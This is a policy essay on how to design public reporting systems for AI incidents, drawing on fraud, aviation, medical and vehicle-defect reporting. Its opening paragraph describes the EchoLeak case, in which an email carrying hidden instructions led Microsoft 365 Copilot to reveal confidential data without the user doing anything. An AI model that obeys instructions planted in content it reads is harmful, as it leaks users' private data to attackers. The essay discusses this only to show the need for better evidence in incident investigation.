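Experts also struggle without these records. In 2025, researchers found a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, that they named EchoLeak. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot reveal confidential data, without the user doing anything. Ezell and colleagues could tell from public information that Copilot's safeguards had failed, but not whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's own or had recognised them as suspicious and obeyed anyway. The model's written reasoning might help settle this, though such reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer.

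*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 public records of events involving AI agents, because general incident databases rarely record how an agent failed. A generative AI agent had acted in 336 of these records, and 81 of those (24%) involved actual harm. This percentage does not measure risk, because the registry also includes demonstrations by researchers.

Even detailed logs may not contain what a harmed person wants to know, because developers keep them mainly to fix faults. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) gives the example of a tool history that shows that an agent sent a message, but not which request authorised the recipient or who can retract the message.

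Companies may also keep logs only briefly. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic normally kept business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days, or up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Some approved customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. The EU AI Act requires companies to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this minimum period could end before anyone notices a slowly developing attack.

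Early reporting is valuable for more kinds of AI incidents than kinds of fraud. In fraud, speed matters mainly for freezing bank transfers, while an AI investigator needs a report before the company deletes its logs. The lesson about collecting evidence is partly reversed, because the most useful thing a person can provide may be a way to find the company's records. People who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID that lets the company find the relevant logs, much as an account number helps a fraud investigator.

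Another lesson from fraud is the importance of narratives, but Pustozerova and colleagues recommend that standardised reports generally avoid free text and use broad categories, so that an unusual combination of details does not identify someone. However, broad categories could hide new types of failure, which are unusual by definition. The proposal makes more sense for companies that can give investigators logs separately than for members of the public, who may have little to offer except a narrative.

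### The company is usually easy to find

Investigators often cannot identify a scammer, but an AI company usually has a known name and address, and often assets that a court can reach. This makes Western Union a better precedent than an overseas romance scammer. The lesson that complaints seldom lead to action therefore applies less to AI incidents, at least where the company may have broken a law.

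A known company poses a different problem because it may control the evidence against itself. Wei and Heim note that firms worried about lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, and that vague rules let firms avoid reporting. Some US states, for example, did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, even if the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

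A grandmother scammed by a caller using a cloned voice cannot identify either the caller or the company that made the voice-cloning software. The lessons from fraud complaint systems apply almost unchanged to AI-assisted scams like this one.

### Many harms have no price

Fraud agencies can add up financial losses and give priority to large ones. Neither method works well for AI incidents such as a wrongful arrest or a chatbot that encourages self-harm. Reported losses can be badly misleading even for fraud, so doing without them is less serious than it seems.

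Wei and Heim reviewed nine industries, including aviation, healthcare and nuclear power, and found that most of their reporting systems do not cover both safety incidents and rights violations. A single system for reporting all AI harms therefore has few precedents for deciding whether an injury is more urgent than a discriminatory decision.

AI companies can often measure how much people use their systems, which makes it possible to calculate an incident rate. This is harder for fraud because nobody knows how many scam calls criminals make. California requires companies in its autonomous vehicle programme to report collisions within ten days and their total autonomous mileage every year. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) used the mileage to calculate incidents per mile from December 2020 to November 2024, and found that the rate fell while the number of incidents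 stayed flat.

Fraud complaints cannot be used to measure how common fraud is, but AI incident reports may partly overcome this limit if companies disclose usage and are also required to report incidents. Voluntary complaints would still miss an unknown share of cases. Chatbot use also has no obvious equivalent to miles driven, since a thousand requests for recipes carry much less risk than a thousand about medicines.

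### Complaint counts cannot predict a catastrophe

Fifty complaints were enough to expose the fake computer technicians because the criminals kept repeating the trick. If an AI model helps someone make a biological weapon, there may be no series of similar complaints beforehand. Investigators would have to recognise the importance of a single report, whereas fraud reports are useful mainly in combination.

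Near misses matter more in AI incident reporting than in fraud reporting. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events, and a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. These ratios come from medicine and may not hold for AI. Studying a chatbot's many small mistakes may also not help anyone judge whether it could carry out a cyberattack.

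Organisations that an AI system has attacked, such as Hugging Face, and developers' staff are the most likely to see the warning signs. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the EU's reporting duty may not cover a break-in that has not yet caused harm.

### Aviation protects people who admit mistakes

The US Aviation Safety Reporting System takes confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers. NASA runs it on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the FAA generally cannot use the reports to punish anyone. The system received more than two million reports between the 1970s and 2023. Consumer Sentinel received more fraud reports than that in 2025 alone, but the aviation reports come from people who understand the equipment.

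Unlike fraud systems, AI incident reporting needs to give people a reason to report their own errors. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a proposal to improve the EU's AI incident reporting by separating reports from legal liability and setting up independent investigators.

Aviation reporting systems can also capture a far larger share of incidents than fraud systems do. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, whereas fewer than 5% of US fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. However, a bird strike is easier to recognise than many frauds, and it happens around people whose job is to maintain safety.

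Protection from punishment could encourage an engineer at an AI company to report a mistake, but it would do little for a customer who has done nothing wrong. This approach has not always worked even in transport. NASA runs a similar system for railways, but only 23 of about 800 US companies had joined by 2022. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to take part, because they compete intensely and have been reluctant to share technical information.

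Independent investigation may be easier to copy. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates major accidents using data from flight recorders and other sensors, then recommends changes but cannot impose them. In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) propose a similar board for AI and automatic recording of a model's technical state during an incident. These recordings would supply the evidence that the woman with the travel assistant lacks, although companies might object to revealing trade secrets.

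### Medicine makes companies and hospitals report

Drug and device manufacturers must by law report problems with their products, while patients and doctors can report voluntarily. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that manufacturers send 90% of the reports in MedWatch, the US Food and Drug Administration's main reporting system. Fraud systems have no real equivalent, because regulators can't make scammers report their own fraud.

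Requiring organizations to report incidents can greatly increase the number of reports. Dixon and Frase compare two systems for reporting medical errors. Over about five years, New York hospitals sent 11,028 reports to the state's mandatory system and 176 to a national voluntary one. Some of the gap may be because the voluntary system covered only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm.

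Mandatory systems also miss cases. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites evidence of low compliance with a duty to report adverse reactions to vaccines. It concludes that reporting works better when reporters share an interest in reducing the risk or receive some legal protection.

Reports from companies and professionals cannot entirely replace reports from the public. In a hospital emergency department that Wei and Heim discuss, staff identified the most new incidents, but patients and their families found others.

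### Car owners can trigger an investigation

Vehicle defect reporting is the closest of these models to a public channel for AI. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, accepts complaints from any driver. It can also demand records from manufacturers and start a recall.

In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating claims that Teslas had broken traffic laws while using Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driver-assistance software. It covers about 2.88 million vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025). The summary in the Center for Auto Safety's *2026 Tesla Model 3* attributes the claims about red lights to 18 complaints, one media report and six crash reports from Tesla.

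Eighteen complaints would be a tiny share of the reports in Consumer Sentinel, but they were useful to NHTSA because it could get more evidence from Tesla. By December the agency knew of 80 possible violations, 62 of them from drivers' complaints, EVMagz reported. It then asked Tesla for internal field reports, crash data and the company's own assessments. Tesla replied that it would have to review thousands of records by hand, according to CBT News.

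Driver complaints and company reports can reveal different problems. An earlier NHTSA investigation into Tesla crashes in fog, dust and sun glare began with four mandatory company reports, including one about a pedestrian's death. But if a car runs a red light without hitting anything, there may be no crash report, so the driver's complaint could be the only warning NHTSA receives.

This system also has weaknesses in reporting and triage. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) explains that the agency opened an audit because Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. The National Law Review describes criticism that NHTSA staff triaged complaints by their rate, the severity of the danger and the likely faulty part, without detailed guidance on how to weigh these factors.

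The Tesla drivers also knew what they were driving and usually whether the software was on. Many people harmed by AI know less about the system involved. A rejected loan applicant, for example, may not know which product was used or who made it.

### Are these better guides than fraud?

The case for preferring these models is strong. They cover identifiable companies and technical failures, and they let investigators examine a serious event without waiting for hundreds of complaints. Fraud agencies have little experience finding out why a complex product failed.

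But most of these systems depend on trained staff or regulated firms, so they are better guides to what companies should report and how experts should investigate than to whether an ordinary person will notice a harm, find the right form and complete it. The vehicle system is the closest comparison, but it covers one kind of product and has one main regulator.

Dixon and Frase's hybrid proposal would combine mandatory reports from companies, voluntary reports of incidents that the law doesn't require anyone to report, and reports from the public. A central authority would set minimum requirements for every agency, which could then adapt them to its own field. Dixon and Frase want to avoid what happened in US healthcare, where national figures were hard to compile because states adopted different lists of reportable events.

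*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* also favours combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from users. It recommends starting with a narrow set of harms, because important reports can get lost in systems that accept too much. This advice suits mandatory reporting better than a public channel, since a narrow definition would exclude vague reports and near misses, which fraud agencies find useful.

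The public part of the hybrid proposal is also the least developed. Dixon and Frase say it should be easy to use, and that the groups most affected by biased AI systems should help design it. Fraud research suggests that ease of use alone may not be enough, because the FTC's simpler form brought in more complaints without closing the racial gaps in reporting.

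## What should a public AI incident reporting system do?

The main purpose of a public AI incident reporting system should be to find AI systems that repeatedly harm people and get them corrected. Other purposes are reasonable, but they lead to different designs.

Wei and Heim divide the design of an incident reporting system into seven dimensions, which make a useful checklist. They don't recommend a single combination, because the best choice depends on who is reporting and why. The last column of the table lists the choices that suit a channel open to everyone, judging by the evidence from fraud complaint systems. In the fourth row, a "hazard" is a fault in a system, and it becomes a "situation" once the outside world is exposed to it.

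| Dimension | Wei and Heim's options | Choice for a public AI channel |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Safety learning or accountability | Accountability, in the sense of getting faults corrected |
| Who reports and who receives | Users, victims, outsiders, companies, employees, governments | Anyone reports to a public agency, which tells the company |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights or security | All three, which staff sort after filing |
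| How far the risk has gone | Hazard, situation, near miss or harm | Near misses and harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Voluntary for the public, mandatory for the company's answer |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential by default, with anonymous reports allowed |
| Action after a report | Sharing, disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing and disclosure as routine, the others where the law allows |

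### One main purpose

The law that sets up the system should state its main purpose, and the agency should publish annual figures that measure progress toward it. For AI incident reporting, these would be the number of AI systems that companies corrected after reports and the time from the first report to the correction. The FTC collects reports mainly for investigators, and many users of its old site thought reporting was a waste of time once they read that a report would not resolve their case.

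A reporting system that prioritizes one purpose will serve the others less well. Wei and Heim find that few systems pursue both learning and accountability, because an engineer who expects a fine is unlikely to report a mistake. In one survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report an incident if the law kept the report out of court. Customers usually aren't reporting their own mistakes, so accountability suits the public channel. Engineers need a separate, confidential channel run by a body that cannot punish them.

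Separate channels only partly resolve the conflict between enforcement and candour. A company answering a complaint about its chatbot will say as little as possible if its explanation could be used in a lawsuit. One compromise would be to keep the company's analysis of the cause out of private lawsuits while still allowing the complaints, the logs and the number of people affected to be used. Western Union's complaint records helped show what it knew about fraud, and a rule that also protected complaints would have hidden them. Even the narrower rule would make it harder for some injured people to prove their case.

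### One way in

People should be able to file a single report about an AI incident without knowing which agency is responsible. Fraud victims have to guess which agency to contact, and those who guess wrong can lose the chance to freeze their money. Inspectors could test an AI reporting system as GAO tested the fraud agencies, by sending invented complaints about products such as a bank's chatbot, a tenant-screening tool and a medical app. Each complaint should reach a body that accepts it within two working days.

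The US Coast Guard's National Response Center already works this way for other emergencies, taking reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea and passing each to the right agency. In cybersecurity, by contrast, Wei and Heim count 22 federal agencies with at least 45 reporting requirements between them, some of which overlap.

A single system could still accept reports through many entry points, as in the Complaints.gov proposal, which Meyer describes as having "no wrong door". This would require agreements with every agency involved, and staff who know what each agency accepts. A mistake in the routing rules could also send hundreds of reports to the wrong place before anyone noticed.

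### The story first, then a few facts

The form should begin with the question "What happened?" and an empty text box, and people should be able to submit it without choosing a category. IC3 dropped its question about crime type because people mostly chose the wrong type. Staff should classify each report after it is submitted. Every few months, a second person should reclassify a random sample, and the agency should publish how often the two classifications agree.

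Sorting 100,000 reports a year at five minutes each would take about 8,300 hours of staff time, or roughly five full-time analysts. A language model could do the first sort, leaving the analysts to check a sample and handle the difficult cases.

Staff should accept reports of near misses as well as harm, since fraud agencies use reports from people who lost nothing to warn others. Wei and Heim caution that ordinary product complaints can overwhelm a system built for safety. The entry point should send consumer disputes, such as a complaint that a paid chatbot plan ran out too soon, to a consumer agency.

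Every agency that receives a report should store the same five facts in the same format:

- the AI system, as the person would describe it
- the deployer, meaning the company or public body that was using it
- the date
- the harm, including any money lost
- the evidence the person has kept

People should be able to mark each answer as known, estimated or unknown, an idea Sidhu and colleagues include in their principles for incident reports. Someone who knows only that "the chat window on a shop's website" gave bad advice should be able to finish the form. Shared fields matter because a loss that a victim mentions only in the CFPB's narrative box is not counted in the FTC's total. Agencies would have to pay for the changes, which the fraud agencies have been reluctant to do.

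Making reports easy to file conflicts with collecting enough detail. When Longpre and colleagues consulted experts about their reporting tool, people who file reports wanted a simple form, while those who receive them wanted enough information to act. The template that Sidhu and colleagues propose marks the model's name and version with an asterisk, which usually means a field is required, but a shop's customer could not supply either.

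Their principles are a better guide than their template. Under them, the first report contains only what the reporter can reasonably provide, and follow-up reports add the rest under the same incident number. In a public system, the customer could describe what happened and the company could supply the model and version. The FTC's redesign is encouraging because people filled in more optional fields once they had told their story. But their narratives were shorter, so analysts would need a way to ask follow-up questions.

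### A reply and a tracking number

Everyone who files a report should get a tracking number immediately, then a message whenever the report is transferred to another body or closed. The last message should state the result, even if it is "no action". To check this, the agency could publish the share of reporters who received a result within 60 days. IC3 never emailed or phoned GAO's undercover auditors, and Meyer describes the FTC's handling of complaints as a "black hole" that makes people less likely to complain again.

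A case number also lets anonymous reporters look up their case and answer questions without giving an email address. The messages are easy to send, but honest ones could discourage reporters, much as seeing Boston's backlog cancelled out residents' gain in trust. An agency that closes nearly every case without action would do better to act on more cases than to make its messages friendlier.

### What the company has to do

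The agency should forward a report to the deployer within one working day. The CFPB's deadlines of 15 days for a first answer and 60 for a final one are a sensible starting point. The agency should publish how often each company misses its deadlines. If the fault lies in a model that another company built, the deployer should have to involve that developer, so that the customer doesn't have to work out who supplied the model.

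The CFPB can send complaints only to companies that have signed up to its portal. An AI reporting system would have the same gap unless the law required companies to take part, which would burden small firms. China already requires generative AI services to give users a way to report problems, according to Wei and Heim. Company practice varies elsewhere. Sidhu and colleagues compared the published safety frameworks of 11 AI developers and found an explicit reporting channel in six.

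The person reporting should decide whether the company learns their name. They could give it only to the agency by reporting confidentially, or to no one by reporting anonymously. Inspectors could file test reports of both kinds and check what reaches the company.

Keeping a reporter's name private has drawbacks because a company cannot refund a customer it cannot identify, and Wei and Heim note that anonymous reports may be less reliable and hard to follow up. A chat reference number can identify someone as surely as a name, so the form should warn people before sending one and let them leave it out.

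### Keeping the logs

The agency should be able to order a company to keep records relevant to a report. It should send the order within two working days and publish the share of orders that companies confirm before the records would normally be deleted. Speed matters, as it does in freezing a bank transfer, because a company that deletes its logs after 30 days may have already deleted the relevant ones by the time a slow agency writes to it.

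Only a law could give the agency this power, and using it would make companies keep private conversations for longer. Sidhu and colleagues warn that collecting less personal data can leave logs without enough detail to trace what happened, and that attackers can sometimes re-identify people in data that companies have disguised. The order should therefore be narrow, perhaps covering the conversation in question, the model version and the settings in force that day. The company would hold these records itself until an investigator with legal authority asked for them. If a company keeps no logs, an order cannot recover them.

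### Counting without double counting

Analysts should link reports about the same fault into one incident record. The record should show how many reports it combines and how many people they cover, including how many were harmed and how many had a near miss. An auditor should be able to retrieve every original report behind any record. It took about 50 similar complaints to expose the fake computer technicians, and merging them into one entry without a count would have hidden the pattern.

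Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring fault should count as one incident or many. Recording both the number of faults and the number of times each occurs avoids this choice. Matching reports from the same person requires some personal details, though, so the system could count someone twice if they report twice anonymously.

Handling complaints one at a time can hide a systematic error. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) examines a municipality that passes complaints about an algorithm's decisions to the caseworker responsible. According to the system's documentation, nobody tracked error metrics. The study concludes that the municipality may be treating each complaint separately, in which case nobody would notice a systematic error or ask the developers to fix it.

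*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people report when they feel that something may have gone wrong with an AI system. The operators of the reporting system then combine these reports over time to evaluate the AI system. No individual has to prove that the AI system is faulty, which suits people who can see only their own case.

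### A survey of people who did not report

Incident reports cannot show how many incidents go unreported, so the agency should pay for a population survey at least every two years and publish the results beside its report totals. Surveys like this have shown that fewer than 5% of American fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau. The FTC's most recent fraud survey dates from 2017, which suggests that the law should set the schedule and budget.

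A survey of moderate size would be enough to estimate roughly what share of cases the system captures. Suppose 2% of adults had suffered a harm in the past year that they blamed on AI. A random sample of 4,000 would include about 80 of them, and the margin of error would put the true rate between about 1.6% and 2.4%. In a country with 250 million adults, that means between 3.9 million and 6.1 million people. If 50,000 people had reported, the system would have captured about 1% of cases. Asking the 80 whether they had reported would be much less informative, because probably no more than two would say yes.

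The survey would still miss people who never suspected AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* describes the route into an incident database as a funnel with six filters. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise it as an AI failure. A record must survive and reach someone who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the report must fall within the database's scope.

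A survey can find people who got past the first two filters and then gave up, but it will miss residents of a postcode that a credit-scoring model penalises if they think they were unlucky.

### Who can read the reports?

Anyone should be able to search the reports by company, system and words in the narrative. The agency should publish a narrative only if the person who filed it agrees, after removing personal details, and should show the company's reply beside it. Regulators who sign a confidentiality agreement could read the full version. The evidence for openness from fraud reporting comes from the CFPB, whose published narratives let outsiders find customers trapped by bank chatbots before any complaint form had a category for that problem.

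Openness conflicts with privacy more for AI incident reports than for banking complaints, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and worst moments. An unusual story can identify someone even when their name is removed. Every year, an independent team should try to identify people from a sample of published reports, and the agency should publish the success rate. If staff are unsure whether a narrative could identify someone, they should withhold it but keep the report in the public count. This would keep some useful narratives hidden, and checking the others would be slow.

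Some details also need to stay private because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, a central collection of unfixed flaws would be a target for attackers. The agency could delay publishing a security flaw until the company has had time to fix it, with a firm limit so that unfixed flaws don't stay secret indefinitely.

Complaint counts also need context. Meyer notes that big companies predictably receive more complaints, and that researchers using CFPB data prefer rates, such as complaints per loan. Calculating a similar rate for chatbots would require companies to disclose how many users their chatbots have.

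### An invented case

Suppose a woman drains her electric water heater to clean it, then asks the chatbot on the manufacturer's website how to restart it. The chatbot tells her to switch on the power and then fill the tank. This is the wrong order, and the empty heater burns out. She pays $900 for a new one and files a report that evening.

| Field | Her entry |
|---|---|
| What happened | "I followed the steps the chat gave me and the heater burnt out. The plumber said you must always fill it first." |
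| AI system | Chat assistant on the manufacturer's website; model unknown |
| Deployer | The manufacturer, known |
| Date | 1 March, known |
| Harm | $900, known; nobody hurt |
| Evidence kept | Two screenshots, the chat reference number and the receipt |
| May the company have your name? | Yes |
| May the agency publish your story? | Yes, without personal details |

She gets a tracking number immediately. The next working day, the agency forwards her report to the manufacturer and orders it to keep the conversation and the chatbot's settings from 1 March.

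On the second day, an analyst classifies the report as a safety incident with a financial loss. A search for "heater" and "fill" finds 11 earlier reports about the same chatbot. Four people had also burnt out their heaters, and seven had noticed the mistake in time. The analyst links all 12 reports and sends the case to the state attorney general's consumer office, because a company gave customers false information. The analyst also sends a copy to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which regulates household products, because the instruction might injure someone. The case does not go to IC3, because nobody set out to deceive her.

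The manufacturer has until day 15 to answer. It finds the conversation, confirms the mistake and refunds the $900. In its final answer, due by day 60, it must state what went wrong, when it corrected the chatbot, which model was involved and how many other customers received the same instruction. It searches its logs, finds 340 such conversations and warns the customers it can reach.

| Incident record | What remains after the case closes |
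|---|---|
| Reports | 12, from 12 people |
| Reported results | 5 losses totalling $3,700, and 7 near misses |
| Known exposure | 340 conversations, from the company's logs |
| System | Chat assistant, with the model and version that the company named |
| Cause | Steps in the wrong order after a change to the online manual (company's account, not verified) |
| Correction | Day 19, which the agency confirmed by asking the chatbot the same question 50 times |
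| Public narratives | 9; the other 3 people declined |

About one in 28 of these conversations led to a report. Fraud agencies can rarely calculate such a figure, though it is not quite a complaint-to-victim ratio because not all 340 customers would have followed the advice.

If the woman had withheld her name and chat reference, she would not have received a refund, but the 12 linked reports could still have led to the correction. If the company had already deleted its logs, her screenshots would have proved the mistake, but nobody would have known about the other conversations. Her case would not count as a critical safety incident in California.

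### A federal incident hub

The proposals differ mainly over who should run the system. *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo by Robusto for the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a voluntary national hub at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's standards agency. Developers, whistleblowers, researchers and people harmed by AI could report both incidents and hazards. The form would allow a lot of information but require very little, and people filing reports could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff.

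NIST already runs a national database of software vulnerabilities and has experts who could analyse incident reports. It is also not a regulator, so companies may be more willing to talk to it. Wei and Heim add that regulators sometimes avoid asking for reports that could make them look bad, which other agencies are less tempted to do.

The same independence would limit what the hub could do for the woman with the water heater. NIST could study her report and use it to improve standards, but it could not make the manufacturer reply, keep its logs or refund her. The proposal better suits the engineer who needs a confidential place to admit a mistake.

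### A hotline run by state attorneys general

Frazier (2026), in *How an AI Hotline Could Help AGs Effectively Govern AI*, proposes a single online portal where consumers would report their experiences with AI, ideally run jointly by all 50 states. State attorneys general enforce consumer protection law, so they could act on what they learned. Frazier favors a dedicated line over adding AI to an existing complaint system because it would collect more precise information, get it to the right people faster and be easier to find. He compares it to 811, the number Americans call before digging so that utility companies can mark buried pipes and cables, because 811 connects callers to the right people faster than 911 would. He allows that the AI line could later merge with other channels.

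Frazier would also invite positive and neutral feedback to make the picture less one-sided. This would help a little, but people who volunteer praise are no more typical than people who complain. A population survey would be more representative, and it wouldn't give analysts thousands of extra reports to read.

A more basic problem with a dedicated line is that people would have to know AI was involved before they chose it. The water heater's owner knew she was talking to a chatbot, but a rejected tenant may not know that software scored her application.

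The Texas Government Code's *Artificial Intelligence System Complaint Web Page* provision requires the attorney general to set up a page where people can complain about AI systems. The attorney general's website directs AI complaints to the privacy complaint form, which also covers data breaches. A burnt-out water heater is not a privacy problem, so its owner might reasonably choose the general consumer form instead.

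### One portal for everything, or the fraud systems we have

Meyer's Complaints.gov would take complaints about any consumer problem, so nobody would need to know whether AI was to blame. She gives the example of a landlord who turns away a young mother because "the computer" rejected her. US law already entitles the woman to an explanation, but she would have to know that and know whom to ask.

Agencies could choose how closely to connect to the portal. Some would only exchange referrals, others would keep their own forms and share data, and a few would replace their old systems. That could help small agencies, some of which Meyer found still tracking complaints in desktop spreadsheets. She suggests that the General Services Administration, which runs shared technology for the US government, could operate the portal. The project's weakness is its scale, because AI reporting would have to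 wait for agencies to agree on many issues when they have not yet agreed on the definition of a scam.

Extending the existing fraud systems would be quicker than building a new one. The FTC and state consumer offices could add one optional question after the narrative, "Was a chatbot or other automated system involved?", with "don't know" among the answers. They already have staff, legal agreements and millions of visitors. A new AI site might struggle to find an audience even with a good form, since even the FTC's redesign brought in no extra visitors.

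Using fraud complaint systems to collect AI incident reports would mean accepting those systems' faults. The FTC does not forward complaints to companies or tell people what happened to their complaints, and it deletes reports after about five years. Adding a question about AI to the complaint form would identify more AI incidents but would not get them corrected.

The best arrangement would probably combine parts of all four. People would report through the consumer forms they already use, with the AI question and the five shared facts added. A thin routing layer like Meyer's first stage would send each report to the company and to a regulator, often a state attorney general. NIST would run the confidential channel for engineers and receive the public reports without names, so its experts could look for patterns across both. The AI question could be added first, because it needs no new agency.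 Requiring companies to answer reports and keep their logs would take legislation.

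## How could a public AI reporting system fail?

A public AI reporting system could have a clear form, tracking numbers and deadlines for companies and still fail. The CFPB's complaint system had all of these when complaints about credit reports overwhelmed it.

### Too many reports

People file complaints in bulk when a complaint can get them something valuable. Lenders check credit bureaus' records of people's debts and repayments before making a loan, so someone who gets a missed payment removed may be able to borrow more cheaply. Credit repair firms charge customers to try to remove such items, and some file CFPB complaints to do so even when the items are accurate.

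Monthly complaints about credit reporting rose from about 70,000 in January 2023 to more than 460,000 in October 2025, according to *Looking Ahead to 2026* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Goodwin. The number of people complaining was smaller, because one submission can name up to four companies and the CFPB counts a complaint for each. The 5.8 million credit reporting complaints of 2025 could have come from as few as 1.5 million submissions.

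The CFPB blames the rise in complaints on credit repair firms and social media influencers, as well as AI tools and new businesses that dispute accurate information to raise customers' credit scores. WTOP's *Should You Even Bother Making a Complaint to the CFPB* (2026) mentions two more benign reasons: more people have heard of the agency, and fewer can afford to overlook a wrongful charge. The National Consumer Law Center (2026) mostly blames the credit bureaus' mistakes. It cites a 2012 FTC study in which one in five consumers had a confirmed error in a credit report, so a small rise in the share who complain would produce a huge number of complaints.

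Estimates of how many complaints are illegitimate vary widely. Mullins (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, says that 95% to 98% of complaints come from credit repair organisations. Santhana, a consultant whose firm searched for identical complaints from different zip codes, estimates that at least 2% are fraudulent. The table lists these estimates with three others.

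| Estimate | Basis | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 95–98% from credit repair organisations | None given | Mullins |
| 45% apparently from a template | Shared wording, in a 2021 study that the bureaus commissioned | CFPB |
| 9% suspected fraud or unauthorised third party | Complaints of all kinds that companies returned in 2025 | CFPB |
| About 3% possibly from an unauthorised third party | Credit reporting complaints flagged in 2024 | National Consumer Law Center |
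| At least 2% fraudulent | Identical wording | Santhana |

None of these figures settles the dispute. The low ones count only the senders who were caught. The 9% figure depends heavily on one bureau's judgement, because that bureau made more than 90% of the returns for suspected fraud, according to the CFPB. Unless fraudsters strongly prefer that bureau, the figure reflects its policy more than the amount of fraud.

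The 95% claim is hard to reconcile with what the bureaus themselves reported. They said they corrected or otherwise changed something in response to 2.1 million complaints in 2025, about two in five of the complaints against them. Some of these changes may have removed accurate items, though, if deleting an item was cheaper than checking it.

An AI reporting system could have the same problem if a report could lead to a refund. The early sign would be that the number of reports grows much faster than the number of people sending them. The agency could then contact a random sample of senders and ask whether they wrote the report and whether it is true. About 400 answers would give a margin of error of five percentage points, which is enough to tell 3% from 95%. But many people would not answer, and those a firm had coached might not admit it.

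### Reports written by AI

CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) lists large language models and AI agents among the factors complicating the agency's work, and the agency repeated this in March 2026. The credit bureaus also blame AI bots, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. Neither CFPB report estimates how many complaints AI wrote, and with no published count, the evidence so far consists of statements from the officials and companies that handle the complaints.

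Santhana's method finds copied text, so it could miss fake reports written by a language model, which can describe one invented event in many different ways. He recommends software that compares meaning instead of exact words. That would catch more fakes, but it would also flag honest reports from customers of the same faulty chatbot, because their stories would resemble each other.

Software that detects AI writing would be a worse filter because it could reject real reports. Someone who struggles with written English may use a chatbot to describe a real injury, and the people who began reporting after the FTC simplified its form were probably weaker writers than those who already reported.

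Checking the facts is safer. A rise in fluent, detailed narratives with no date, receipt or chat reference number would be a reason to look closer. If a report includes a reference number, the company can compare the story with its logs. This helps less when the person withheld the number for privacy or never had one, and it makes the company a judge of complaints against itself.

### Filters that discard true reports

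A bad filter can leave complaints unaddressed. In 2020 and 2021, the credit bureaus Equifax, Experian and TransUnion declined to deal with many complaints because they suspected that a third party had sent them. CFPB (2023) reproduces a standard reply that lists the grounds for suspicion, including a narrative similar to at least 20 others within 45 days.

These screens caught people who had copied sample letters that the CFPB and the FTC publish for consumers. CFPB (2022) concluded that it was increasingly difficult to tell a credit repair firm's template from a consumer's without contacting the consumer.

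The bureaus relaxed their screens in 2022, which allowed the CFPB to compare results before and after the change. The bureaus reported giving relief, usually a change to the credit report, in 14% of the complaints that passed the strict screens and in more than 56% afterwards. If the strict screens had removed mostly worthless complaints, relief should have been more common before the change than after it. The CFPB compared only complaints that received an individual answer from employees who had worked in both periods.

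This is good evidence that the screens discarded valid complaints, but the size of the difference is uncertain. In 2022, after the CFPB publicly criticised them, the bureaus also began taking longer over complaints and writing more specific answers, which probably led to some of the extra relief.

A rule that rejects reports with similar narratives would do even more damage in an AI reporting system, because a faulty chatbot can give hundreds of people the same wrong answer. Such a rule could also have excluded the 50 complaints that exposed the fake computer technicians.

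The CFPB now tries to stop unsuitable complaints before people file them. In February 2026 it added three pages of warnings that people should first dispute an error with the credit bureau and wait 45 days. It has since started requiring people who create an online account to verify a mobile phone number as well as an email address. The National Consumer Law Center objects that the law does not require people to go to the bureau first. It also says that about 30% of credit reporting complaints in 2024 concerned improper use of a report, which the bureaus' dispute process does not cover.

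The Consumer Data Industry Association (2026), the credit bureaus' trade association, asked the CFPB to go further and limit the number of complaints from one phone number or internet address. In National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*, Dean Kaplan, who runs a debt collection agency, warns that such limits would hurt families who share a phone and people who file from libraries, shelters and legal aid offices. The association proposes letting organisations register to file for several people, which would help legal aid offices but not people who file on their own from a library computer.

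Any agency that filters reports could investigate a random sample of the rejected ones as if it had accepted them. If the sampled reports lead to corrections nearly as often as accepted ones do, the filter is failing. These investigations would take staff time, much of it spent on worthless reports.

### False reports against a company

Some complaints accuse the wrong company or describe something that never happened. Auto Remarketing's *AFSA offers 8 recommendations to smooth CFPB complaint database issues* reports that lenders receive complaints from people who are not their customers. The Consumer Data Industry Association says people often blame a credit bureau for a lender's mistake.

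These complainants are mostly confused or hoping to gain something. A public database of AI incidents could also attract people who want to damage a company, such as a competitor or an organised group of critics. Inventing a conversation with a chatbot takes almost no effort, and a frightening story could drive customers away. Analysts should be suspicious of a burst of reports about one product from new accounts if the company can't match any of the reports to a real conversation.

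One remedy is to let the company reject reports it cannot match to its records. The bureaus' trade association made a similar proposal, asking that a complaint be excluded from the totals if the bureau had no record of an earlier request from that person.

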